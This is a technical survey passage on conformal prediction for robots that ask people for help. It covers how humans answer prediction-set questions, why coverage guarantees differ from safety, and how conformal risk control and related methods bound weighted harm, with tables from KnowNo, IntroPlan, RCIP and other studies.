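The bound counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't capture another kind of human error: picking the least bad option when the correct one is missing, instead of halting the robot. The task fails either way, but picking an option makes the robot do something wrong.

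### Do people pick the right answer when they see it?

The best evidence on how people use conformal sets comes from classification tasks, not robots. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 600 paid participants from the general public, 450 in the main experiment and 150 in follow-up tests. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group got no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three. Participants could answer outside the set.

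Conformal sets improved accuracy on all three tasks compared with both no help and top-three lists. The effect sizes in the table are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size | Model's top answer correct | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
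| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On the emotion task, people were right 59.1 percent of the time when given conformal sets and 55.4 percent when given three answers. Judging from the effect sizes, people without help got about half right. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

These results are encouraging for conformal sets but not for KnowNo's premise. The emotion sets contained the right answer 91.8 percent of the time, so people must have answered wrongly in more than a third of the cases where the right answer was in the set. The error rate was probably higher still for sets with several answers, because people did best when the set held only one. A robot following KnowNo's rules wouldn't ask for help when the set held only one answer.

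The reliability of a person's answer depends on what the robot asks. Someone who wants the plastic bowl knows it, and should rarely choose the other one except by a slip. But a user may not know whether a bowl is microwave-safe, and a participant may misjudge a stranger's comment. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people were, even when they were given conformal sets. When the model is more accurate than the person, a robot would do better to act on its best guess than to ask.

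People also tended to struggle with the same examples as the model. Without help, they did worse on examples with large conformal sets. If that holds for factual questions in a kitchen, a robot will mostly ask about cases that people find hard, and h will be higher than a test on ordinary cases suggests. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without them on some kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

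### Making people choose from the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a larger study of whether people should be free to answer outside the set. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers as they sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier that produced the sets was right 84.8 percent. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also choose "Other" and name a different category.

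People did better under the strict version at every competitive error level. In the lenient version, they sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often got it wrong when the set contained it. The comparison doesn't show how many of those errors came from choosing "Other" needlessly and how many from choosing the wrong option in the set.

The result may not apply to questions about what the user wants. These participants were less accurate than the classifier, so overruling them often helped, but a household user usually knows their own wishes better than the planner does. KnowNo's rule falls between the two versions, because the person can reject the whole set by halting the robot but can name another action only if "an option not listed here" is in the set.

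The study also found that, except on easy images, people were more accurate with smaller sets, provided the set contained the right answer. So h rises as the sets grow. Lowering ε reduces the planner's misses but increases the person's errors, and the error level with the highest coverage may not be the one with the most completed tasks.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore choose the error level by testing it on people. With 400 calibration examples, there are 400 possible thresholds, and trying each one once would take 400 answers. To save answers, they assume that a person who picks the right answer from one set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, and that a person who fails would also fail with a larger set. Each answer then settles at least about half of the remaining thresholds, so one round takes about nine answers. Nobody can test this assumption directly,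 because it is about what the same person would have done with a different set. When the researchers scrambled answers across all the images to violate it, one version of the method still chose a threshold whose accuracy was 3.8 percent below the best.

### When the list makes a right answer wrong

Higher average accuracy can hide cases in which the prediction set caused a person to answer wrongly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts a case as harmful if a person would have been right alone but is wrong when they have to choose from the set. This "counterfactual harm" refers to the wrong answer, not to an injury. It is judged case by case, so a set can help a person on one image and harm the same person on the next.

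Suppose people would get 760 of 1,000 cases right alone, and the sets miss the right answer in 100 cases (invented figures).

| | Right answer in the set | Right answer missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Wrong alone | 200 | 40 | 240 |

If the sets also help people answer 150 of the 200 cases in the lower left correctly, accuracy rises from 76 to 85 percent. But people get 60 cases wrong that they would have got right without the sets.

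The harm rate of 6 percent in this example depends on the assumption that a smaller set containing the right answer never makes a person switch to a wrong one. Under that assumption, researchers can estimate harm from people's unaided answers and the sets alone, before anyone uses the system. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that smaller sets containing the right answer help on average. The weaker assumption only limits the harm rate to a range, here 6 to 26 percent, because some of the 700 people in the upper left might do worse with the set while others in the lower left do better. Straitouri and colleagues report that this range is often wide in practice.

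They examined five image classifiers using people's unaided answers and a statistical model of how people choose from sets. For one of the classifiers, they also used the real choices from the 2,751-person study. Every threshold that removed any options caused some harm. They used conformal risk control to find thresholds that kept the average harm rate below a chosen limit. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1 percent limit. The method treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so confusing two drinks would count the same as heating the metal bowl.

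KnowNo's halt can prevent such a harmful choice by leaving the task unfinished, but only if the person notices that the right option is missing. The strict version of the image study had no equivalent to this halt.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the forced choice to several people and derives a lower bound on the accuracy of the combined system. In a household, a second person could catch the first person's mistakes. But if both must choose from the same set, neither can choose an option missing from it.

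### What the question leaves out

A prediction set shows the person which options passed the threshold, but not why. The metal and plastic bowls could both pass because the instruction was ambiguous, because the camera couldn't distinguish the bowls, or because the planner had rarely encountered similar tasks. The person should state a preference in the first case, look at the counter in the second, and check the whole plan in the third.

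The set also doesn't show how strongly the planner favours each option. With the earlier threshold of 0.18, confidences of 0.55 and 0.38 produce the same pair of bowls as 0.80 and 0.19. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's scores and ranking, and told participants only how often the sets contained the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a conformal set is underdefined. If each option had a calibrated probability, the person could weigh the chance of a mistake against its consequences. The 90 percent coverage is an average over tasks and applies to the whole set, so it doesn't support that calculation.

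The set doesn't indicate which option is dangerous. "The metal bowl or the plastic bowl?" presents the two as equally reasonable, and a person in another room may answer without thinking about the microwave. Turning the set into an ordinary question can hide more. In the food-sorting experiment, Ren and colleagues could replace the options of putting peanut butter on the blue plate or the green plate with "Do you like peanut butter or not?" This is easier to answer, but the person no longer sees what the robot will do. The coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that the question represents the set faithfully.

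An unlisted action is easy to overlook too, because the person sees "an option not listed here" only if it passes the threshold. Makers could add this option to every question, and with a perfect helper this could only increase the number of completed tasks. But the lenient image study suggests that real people might then reject a list that contains the right answer.

A robot that asks for help on most tasks also needs its user to keep paying attention. Cresswell and colleagues asked each participant 50 or 100 test questions, but they compared accuracy over the whole session, so their main results don't show whether people became careless as it went on. They also paid a bonus for correct answers, which few household users will get.

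### Learning from a person whose wishes change

An answer that differs from the calibration labels isn't necessarily a mistake, because people change what they want. The method by Zhao and colleagues, whose threshold updates and simulated cup experiment appeared earlier, is designed for this situation. It is a form of interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns from demonstrations and then collects corrections while it works. Their version, ConformalDAgger, repeats these steps:

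1. The robot predicts its next movement and puts a calibrated interval around it.
2. If the interval is wide, the robot asks the expert what to do. If it is narrow, the robot acts alone, though the expert may still step in.
3. Whenever the expert supplies a movement, the robot checks whether it was inside the interval and updates the threshold.
4. After the episode, the robot adds the expert's movements to its training data and retrains.

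In a test on a real robot arm, the expert first demonstrated wiping a drawn line off a surface with a straight stroke and later switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty rose after the switch. As in the simulation, it asked for more help than the disagreement-based method and learned the new stroke faster.

Coverage approaches its target only gradually. With a constant step size γ, nonconformity scores between 0 and B, and a probability p of seeing each label, the expected share of misses after T steps differs from ε by at most

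(B/γ + 1/p) / T.

For B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the difference can be 25 percentage points after 100 steps and 2.5 points after 1,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for a limited time, and use experiments to show that the method is useful over shorter periods. In a test on share prices in which the program received only a tenth of the labels, small and medium step sizes kept coverage near 90 percent with narrow intervals, while a large step size made them much wider.

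The formula also requires that the chance of seeing a label not depend on whether the interval missed. A person who watches the robot and steps in mainly when it is about to go wrong violates this condition. The robot then sees too many of its misses and becomes more cautious than necessary. If the person steps in less often than expected, but without regard to errors, the intervals just adapt more slowly.

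The method treats whatever the expert does as correct, so it can't tell a new preference from a mistake and adds both to the training data. Combining it with KnowNo's questions would create another problem. Zhao and colleagues' expert can supply any movement, including one outside the interval, but a person who chooses from a prediction set always gives an answer inside it. The robot would therefore record a hit every time and ask less and less. To prevent this, the robot would have to count each halt as a miss, and the person would have to halt it whenever the right option was missing from the set.

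## Why a covered label is not the same as a safe action

KnowNo's guarantee limits how often the prediction set misses the correct label. A missed label can cause a fire, waste a trip to the fridge or have no effect. A robot can also cause harm when its set contains the correct label. The safety that coverage provides depends on which of these events ε limits.

### What ε limits and what it leaves out

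In these examples, the person wants the plastic bowl heated or wants a Coke.

| What happens | Example | Missed label? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong singleton that does damage | the set holds only the metal bowl | yes | the microwave may catch fire |
| Wrong singleton that is merely useless | the set holds only the Sprite | yes | the person gets the wrong drink |
| Missed label in a larger set | the set holds the metal bowl and a sponge | yes | no harm, if the person halts the robot |
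| Covered set with a dangerous option | the set holds both bowls | no | a fire is possible if the person picks the metal bowl |
| Correct action with a bad side effect | the set holds only the plastic bowl, but the arm knocks over a glass | no | broken glass |

The error level limits the combined frequency of the cases marked "yes", but not the frequency of those marked "no". An empty prediction set also misses the correct label, but KnowNo's robot asks for help when the set is empty.

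### How often the robot is wrong when it acts alone

Every missed label belongs to a singleton, a larger set or an empty set, so

P(wrong singleton) + P(miss in a larger set) + P(empty set) = P(miss) ≤ ε.

Wrong singletons therefore make up at most a share ε of all tasks. Among the tasks on which the robot acts alone, they can be much more common:

P(wrong | singleton) ≤ ε / P(singleton).

At ε = 0.15, the bound allows a robot that acts alone on 60 percent of tasks to be wrong on up to 25 percent of those. If it acts alone on 20 percent of tasks, it can be wrong on up to 75 percent of them, and if it acts alone on 15 percent or fewer, it can be wrong on all of them.

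*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact error rate among singletons for problems with two labels. A set with both labels can't miss the correct one, so if overall coverage is exactly 1 − ε, the error rate among singletons is (ε − share of empty sets) / share of singletons. With five options, sets of two or three can also miss the correct one, and those misses must be subtracted too. Counting them requires labels, but the upper bound requires only the number of singletons, so a robot's makers can estimate it from unlabelled tasks.

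The robot acts on a selected group of tasks, but the guarantee applies to all tasks taken together. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* that a set containing every label never misses, so all the misses fall among the sets that someone might act on. They instead control the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the selected cases.

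Lowering ε is a crude way to get a similar result. To limit errors to 15 percent of unassisted actions when the robot acts alone on 22.5 percent of tasks, the makers would need ε = 0.15 × 0.225, or about 0.034. But a lower ε enlarges the prediction sets, so the robot acts alone less often and the makers must recompute the bound. Solomon and colleagues avoid this with a method that jointly selects which cases to act on and which set to give for each. They tested it on classification data, not robots.

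A wrong singleton also requires the planner to be confident in a wrong option. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) try to improve coverage in such cases by calibrating on both the classifier's confidence and an estimate of how far the classifier is from the best possible one. On image datasets, this generally made coverage more even across groups.

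### KnowNo's unassisted errors

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo to compare it with IntroPlan, and their results show how the misses were split between singletons and other sets. Their over-stepping rate is the share of the robot's unassisted choices that are wrong, but it may also count overconfident choices that turn out to be right. If a robot brings a Coke without asking when a Sprite was equally plausible, that might count as over-stepping even if the person wanted the Coke.

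On the hazardous household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo missed the person's intent on 15.5 percent of all tasks and over-stepped on about 8 percent, roughly half of those misses. In most of the other misses, the person would have had a chance to halt the robot. When the robot acted alone, it would have been right only about 65 percent of the time for a user who asked for 85 percent success.

The 8 percent is approximate. It comes from applying the 35.3 percent rate to the 45 tasks on which the robot acted alone, but no whole number of errors in 45 tasks gives that rate, while 12 errors in 34 tasks does. The other 11 tasks could have had empty sets, since the published help rate counts only sets with more than one option. Over-stepping would then affect 6 percent of all tasks.

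The split varies widely between models and datasets. All four rows have the same 85 percent target, and the last column is ε divided by the share of tasks on which the robot acted alone.

| Tasks and model | Missed intent | Acted alone | Over-stepped when alone | Over-stepped, of all tasks | Limit when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, GPT-4 Turbo | 15.5% | 22.5% | 35.3% | 8% | 67% |
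| Hazardous, GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 27.3% | 2% | none |
| Original kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 17.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% | 11% | 54% |
| Original kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 17.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% | 15% | 59% |

The miss rates are nearly the same, but unassisted errors range from 2 to 15 percent of all tasks. In the last row, the robot was wrong on more than half of the tasks it did alone, which is as often as the bound allows.

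### Unsafe actions and unsafe options

Liang and colleagues also measured safety directly. The unsafe rate is the share of tasks on which the robot is certain and its action is unsafe. The unsafe contamination rate is the share of prediction sets that include a potentially unsafe option. These are the results for the 200 hazardous household tasks:

| Method | Unsafe action, GPT-4 Turbo | Set with unsafe option, GPT-4 Turbo | Unsafe action, GPT-3.5 | Set with unsafe option, GPT-3.5 |
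|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| IntroPlan, calibrated | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IntroPlan, uncalibrated | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

With the weaker model, KnowNo acted unsafely on one task, compared with two for the stronger model, but 24 of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 14. It asked for help on 94 percent of tasks, so it rarely had the chance to act unsafely on its own, but it offered the person unsafe options more often.

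The coverage theorem bounds only how often the correct option is missing from a set, not how often a set contains an unsafe option. Adding a wrong option never lowers coverage, and a set that contains every option always counts as a success. A stricter error level can only add options, so it can increase the share of sets with an unsafe option.

The theorem also does not bound the unsafe rate by itself. An unsafe singleton counts as a missed label only if the labeller marked another option as correct. If this holds for every unsafe singleton, the theorem limits the unsafe rate to 15 percent, far above the 1 percent in the table. Counting unsafe actions gives a tighter limit: two in 200 tasks imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate below about 3 percent, provided that future tasks come from the same source and the researchers recognised every unsafe action.

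Researchers have to calibrate on dangerous cases to get a conformal guarantee about danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) does this for robot warning systems, to limit the share of unsafe situations that trigger no warning. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a world model's failure predictions on robot movements that had spilled a bottle, so that the robot would accept a spill-causing movement with probability at most α. When a prediction exceeds the calibrated threshold, a fallback controller takes over.

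### The case for coverage as a safety measure

Ren and colleagues present asking for help partly as a safety measure. They introduce KnowNo with the example of the metal bowl, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. The senior author, Anirudha Majumdar, warns in Princeton University's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) that a robot that blindly follows a language model's plans could act unsafely.

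The best argument that coverage limits harm assumes that the robot does harm only when it acts alone on a wrong option. Every harmful act then follows from a prediction set whose only option is wrong, so the rate of harm is at most ε. There is some evidence of a benefit from the office kitchen, where asking for help cut the share of failed plans from 38 to 13 percent, even though KnowNo had no information about which mistakes were dangerous. It therefore acted alone on a wrong option in at most 13 percent of tasks, and probably fewer.

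The argument requires four premises:

1. The option labelled correct is never harmful in itself.
2. Carrying it out has no harmful side effects.
3. When the robot asks, the person never picks a harmful option.
4. Coverage holds on the tasks the robot meets.

KnowNo's labels mark what the person wants, even if that is a metal bowl in the microwave, so they need not meet the requirement that correct options be harmless. Liang and colleagues tell the planner to choose "an option not listed here" when an instruction is unsafe, and they define the goal of these tasks as complying safely. This makes it more plausible that correct options are harmless, but that still depends on what the labeller knows. One of their worked examples accepts a plastic plate for heating food in a microwave, although some plastic plates melt.

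The premise about side effects looks weakest. "Put the bowl in the microwave" doesn't specify how hard the arm may push or what it may knock over on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots for such effects using rules that the original benchmarks did not include. These rules forbid, for example, contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Across nine control policies on kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one applicable rule. Some thresholds are strict enough that harmless movements break them, so these figures are not rates of damage, but they do show how much a success label can omit.

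Other tests of household agents found similar gaps. In one part of *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested, but 41 percent of its runs both completed the task and were unsafe. *IS-Bench* (2025) gave agents explicit safety conditions and concluded that their main weakness was failing to recognise risks rather than to follow the conditions. A planner that doesn't recognise a hazard has no reason to lower its confidence in the action that causes it.

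The person who answers also has to avoid every dangerous option the robot presents. Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo on a separate collection of safety-critical scenarios, such as requests to microwave a metal bowl. It succeeded on 83 percent, close to the target, but 64 percent of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option. Since it asked for help on 78 percent of tasks, at least 42 percent of all tasks involved a question with a dangerous choice. If people picked that choice in one such question in 20, the robot would act unsafely on at least another 2 percent of tasks. Those tasks would still count as covered under the guarantee if the safe option was also in the set.

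Coverage can fail if the robot's tasks change after calibration. Even if average coverage holds, the robot's prediction set could miss the correct label on every task in a hazardous group. The bound on harm would still hold, but every permitted error could be dangerous.

Even if all four premises hold, the bound allows many errors. A robot that does ten tasks a day at ε = 0.15 may miss the correct label about 550 times a year. Reducing that to about four would require ε = 0.001 and at least 999 calibration tasks. With exactly 999, the threshold would be the lowest confidence the planner gave to any correct option during calibration, so the robot would probably ask for help on nearly every task.

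### One error level for a wrong drink and a fire

Users can choose a different error level, ε, for each robot. Princeton University gives the example of a surgical robot, which should have a much lower error tolerance than one that tidies a living room. But a surgical robot can also make trivial mistakes, and a living-room robot can start a fire. Ordinary calibration applies the same ε to all of a robot's mistakes, however serious they are.

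Calibration counts every error equally, however much harm it causes. Each task scores 0 if the set contains the correct label and 1 if it doesn't, and ε limits the average. Suppose two robots each act on a wrong singleton in 100 of 1,000 tasks. The first brings the wrong drink all 100 times, while the second brings the wrong drink 99 times and starts one fire. If a wrong drink counts as 1 unit of harm and a fire as 10,000 (invented figures), the first robot's total is 100 and the second's is 10,099, but both have 90 percent coverage. Fan and colleagues criticise yes-or-no safety checks for a similar reason, because under a limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons counts the same as an impact of 500.

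The user also cannot assume that serious errors will be a small share of the total. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for household agents, reports that strong models can identify unsafe actions accurately when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but still have difficulty planning long tasks safely, particularly when the hazards are severe.

With a single threshold for all tasks, the makers can reduce the permitted number of fires only by lowering ε for every task, which also makes the robot ask more questions about drinks. A separate threshold for hazardous tasks lets them be stricter where more is at stake, but within that group, heating the metal bowl and fetching an unwanted sponge still count as equal errors.

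## Bounding expected harm in place of missed labels

Conformal risk control generalises conformal prediction. It limits the average of a loss, a number that the robot's makers assign to each outcome, instead of how often the prediction set misses the correct label. The makers can therefore assign a larger loss to a fire than to a wrong drink. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the method works for a broad class of losses. The user chooses a risk budget α, the largest expected loss they will accept.

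### From missed labels to an average loss

The method adjusts a single setting, c, that makes the robot more cautious as it rises. For example, a higher c could lower the confidence an option needs to enter the prediction set. The loss has to meet three conditions:

- It never exceeds a known maximum, B.
- On any given task, more caution never increases it.
- At the most cautious setting, it is at most α on every task.

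For each setting, the makers work out the loss L_i(c) that the robot would have incurred on each of the N calibration tasks. They then choose the least cautious setting for which

(L_1(c) + … + L_N(c) + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the new task's unknown loss. If no setting passes, the robot uses the most cautious one.

The proof compares this rule with an imaginary one, in which the makers also know the new task's loss and choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all N + 1 tasks is at most α. If the tasks are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new task under the imaginary rule is at most α. The real rule replaces the new task's loss with B, which is at least as large, so its setting is at least as cautious. Since more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss under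 the real rule is also at most α.

Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The condition becomes (misses + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α. With 19 calibration tasks and α = 0.10, it allows one miss, so the threshold must cover 18 of the 19 tasks. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the same threshold, the 18th smallest score.

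As with coverage, the guarantee holds on average over tasks and calibration sets. It is also fairly tight. For independent tasks and smoothly varying losses that are never negative, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(N + 1). When they used the method to mark polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10 percent on the expected share of polyp pixels missed, it missed an average of 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits of the data.

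### A loss for a robot that acts or asks

For a robot that can ask for help, a natural loss is the harm its action does when it acts alone, and 0 when it asks. In the example of the two bowls, the planner gives the metal bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the plastic one 0.38. Suppose heating the metal bowl has a loss of 1. Under KnowNo's rules, the loss depends on the confidence threshold as follows:

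| Threshold | Prediction set | Robot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.55 | empty | asks | 0 |
| above 0.38, up to 0.55 | metal | heats the metal bowl | 1 |
| 0.38 or lower | metal, plastic | asks | 0 |

Lowering the threshold is meant to make the robot more cautious, but here the loss rises from 0 to 1 before it falls again, so the empty set breaks the second condition. Without that condition, the guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever budget the user chose.

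The makers can fix this by always keeping the planner's top option in the set. The robot then acts on that option if no other option reaches the threshold, and asks for help otherwise. In the example, the loss is 1 for any threshold above 0.38 and 0 for any lower one. A more general fix replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which gives the same result here.

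Makers who keep a non-monotonic loss need far more data. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves a bound on the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1, if makers choose from a fixed grid of settings, the tasks are independent and the safest setting has no loss. The bound is α plus a term that shrinks slowly with more data. With 101 settings and 400 tasks, the extra term is about 12 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes nearly 70,000 tasks. Losses that change gradually with the setting can have much tighter bounds.

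In an invented example of the repaired rule, a fire has a loss of 1, a wrong drink has a loss of 0.1, α = 0.02, and there are 199 calibration tasks. The planner's top choice would start a fire in 4 of these tasks and bring the wrong drink in 30.

| Threshold for the second-best option | Fires | Wrong drinks | Total loss | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never asks | 4 | 30 | 7.0 | 4.0% |
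| 0.30 | 3 | 18 | 4.8 | 2.9% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.3% |

Of the thresholds shown, the makers would choose 0.20, the least cautious one that meets the budget.

A loss like this can include harm that coverage leaves out. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way to the microwave, the makers can count the broken glass even though the robot chose the correct option. But they have to simulate each action, try it or ask someone to judge what it would have done. CORA, the gate for phone agents by Feng and colleagues, uses a simpler loss that is 1 if the agent carries out an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

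Harm that follows a question is harder to include. Suppose the robot's top option is the plastic bowl, but when asked, the person picks the metal one by mistake. Asking then does more harm than acting, which breaks the second condition again. Giving every question a loss of 0 avoids the problem, but it assumes that people never choose a harmful option.

### What a 2 percent budget permits

With these weights, the guarantee is

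P(fire) + 0.1 × P(wrong drink) ≤ 0.02.

Very different robots satisfy it. Each row of the table uses up the whole budget.

| Fires per 1,000 tasks | Wrong drinks per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 190 |
| 0 | 200 |

The weights treat one fire as equal to ten wrong drinks, which hardly any household would accept. If the makers instead count a fire as 10,000 times worse than a wrong drink, a wrong drink has a loss of 0.0001. A budget of 0.001 then allows at most one fire per 1,000 tasks. But the robot could bring the wrong drink nearly every time and use only a tenth of the budget.

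A strict budget for serious harm also requires a lot of data. Even if the robot causes no loss on any calibration task, the corrected average is B/(N + 1), so the makers need

N ≥ B/α − 1.

With B = 1, a 2 percent budget requires at least 49 calibration tasks and a 0.1 percent budget at least 999, the same minimums as for coverage. With exactly 999, the total calibration loss has to be zero, so the robot must ask on every calibration task where its top choice would have caused any loss, even a wrong drink. To allow no more than one fire in 10,000 tasks, the makers need 9,999 examples, which would take about 37 hours to label at KnowNo's pace.

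The mathematics does not determine the weights, and the budget α has no meaning without them. Halving every weight while keeping α the same doubles the harm the robot is allowed to do. A robot's buyer may be able to choose α, but its makers will probably have chosen the weights. The neighbours, who would also suffer from a fire, will have had no say in either choice.

*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) shows how such choices can determine which policy is best. It compares language models that answer a question directly, look up information, defer or abstain, using a loss that combines wrong answers, operating cost and unsupported claims. Abstaining counts as a wrong answer with no cost or risk, so its loss is 1. On the HallusionBench benchmark, answering directly had an average loss of 1.085, so the best fixed policy was always to abstain. With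 small enough weights on cost and unsupported claims, answering directly would have had a lower loss than abstaining.

### Separate budgets and worst cases

The makers can avoid trading fires against drinks by giving each its own budget, such as 0.1 percent for fires and 10 percent for wrong drinks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they can calibrate the setting for each loss separately and then use the most cautious result. Both guarantees hold because extra caution never increases either loss. The fire budget still requires 999 examples and would probably determine how often the robot asks. *MultiRisk* (2025) extends the idea to systems with several thresholds, where raising one threshold may increase a loss while raising another may reduce it. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a general way to improve on any valid rule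 for choosing the setting, including the standard one.

Another approach is to limit conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst tasks, such as the 5 percent with the highest losses. In 1,000 tasks, that is 50 tasks. For the robot that starts 20 fires and makes no other mistakes, the average loss over those 50 tasks is 20/50, or 0.4. For the robot that brings 200 wrong drinks, it is 0.1. The average over all 1,000 tasks is 0.02 for both.

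The original paper left open whether a conformal method could control this quantity. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, show that it can, by applying conformal risk control to a transformed loss,

t + max(0, L − t) / s,

where s is the share of tasks in the tail and t is a number the makers fix without using the calibration data. With s = 0.05 and t = 0.1, harmless tasks and wrong drinks both count as 0.1, while a fire counts as 18.1. A budget of 0.2 then allows fires in about 0.6 percent of tasks, however many wrong drinks there are. It also requires at least 179 calibration tasks, compared with four for the same budget on the ordinary average. Yeh and colleagues tested their methods on tumour images and the operation of battery storage, not on robots.

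Makers can also limit the probability that the loss exceeds a chosen level. If that level lies between the loss for a wrong drink and the loss for a fire, this is again equivalent to limiting the expected value of a 0–1 loss that counts only fires.

### Limiting mistakes and questions together

A user may want to limit the number of questions as well as the number of mistakes. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) limits both with Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP). The robot predicts what the person might intend, plans an action for each plausible intent, and asks only if the actions differ. If vegetables and other produce go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to know which category the person has in mind. If the set of plausible intents is empty, the robot stops and the task counts as a failure.

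RCIP has two losses. The first is 1 if the right action is missing from the set, and the second is 1 if the set contains more than one action. Larger sets reduce the first loss but tend to increase the second, so no setting is the most cautious for both, and ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. RCIP uses a related method, Learn then Test, which doesn't need losses to move in one direction. It tests many combinations of settings on calibration tasks and keeps those that pass, as Quach and colleagues did for sampled answers, but here each combination has to pass for both risks. The combinations come from 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures, which sharpen or flatten the confidence scores. With 400 calibration tasks, every combination kept satisfies both limits for at least 99 percent of calibration sets. If none passes, the user has to relax a limit or find a better predictor.

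The limit on questions is weaker in tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can put the robot in situations that the calibration data don't represent. The help rate is then guaranteed only to stay within the sum of the two budgets. With budgets of 15 percent for missed actions and 30 percent for questions, the robot may ask for help in up to 45 percent of episodes.

The researchers tested RCIP on four tasks:

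- Hallways: a simulated car has to get past another car whose driver has secretly chosen one of five narrow hallways.
- Shared home: a simulated robot moves around a house while a person collects objects, and must stay at least a metre away.
- Sorting: a robot arm infers how a person is sorting household items into three bins, with confidence scores from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images.
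- Two arms: a pair of robot arms puts an item in the bin the person means when several would fit.

The table compares RCIP with KnowNo at the same target for including the right action. The help rates are shares of whole episodes.

| Task | Target | RCIP: success | RCIP: help | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 85% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
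| Shared home | 85% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Two arms | 75% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

RCIP asked for much less help in the simulations and somewhat less on the real robots. Its help rate of zero in the shared home is hard to interpret, since a robot that always acted on its top choice succeeded only 61 percent of the time. Changing the temperature can alter which action ranks first when several intents lead to the same action, but that seems unlikely to explain a gain of 25 percentage points.

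Better predictors further reduced RCIP's help rate in the hallways, from 27 to 4 to 0 percent, while success rose from 86 to 87 to 100 percent.

Neither of RCIP's losses measures harm. Driving into an occupied hallway and putting a carrot in the wrong bin each count as one missed action. For single decisions, RCIP could add a graded harm score with its own limit, but the proof for longer tasks covers only losses that record whether an event happened.

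### A helpful model and a cautious one

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control to graded harm in a system that chooses between possible replies to a prompt. A "Primary" model scores the replies for helpfulness, and the system keeps every reply whose score is within a margin λ of the best. If only one is left, the system returns it. Otherwise a more cautious "Guardian", which can be another model or a person, chooses from this set. The top reply always stays in the set, so the set is never empty and a wider margin never increases the loss.

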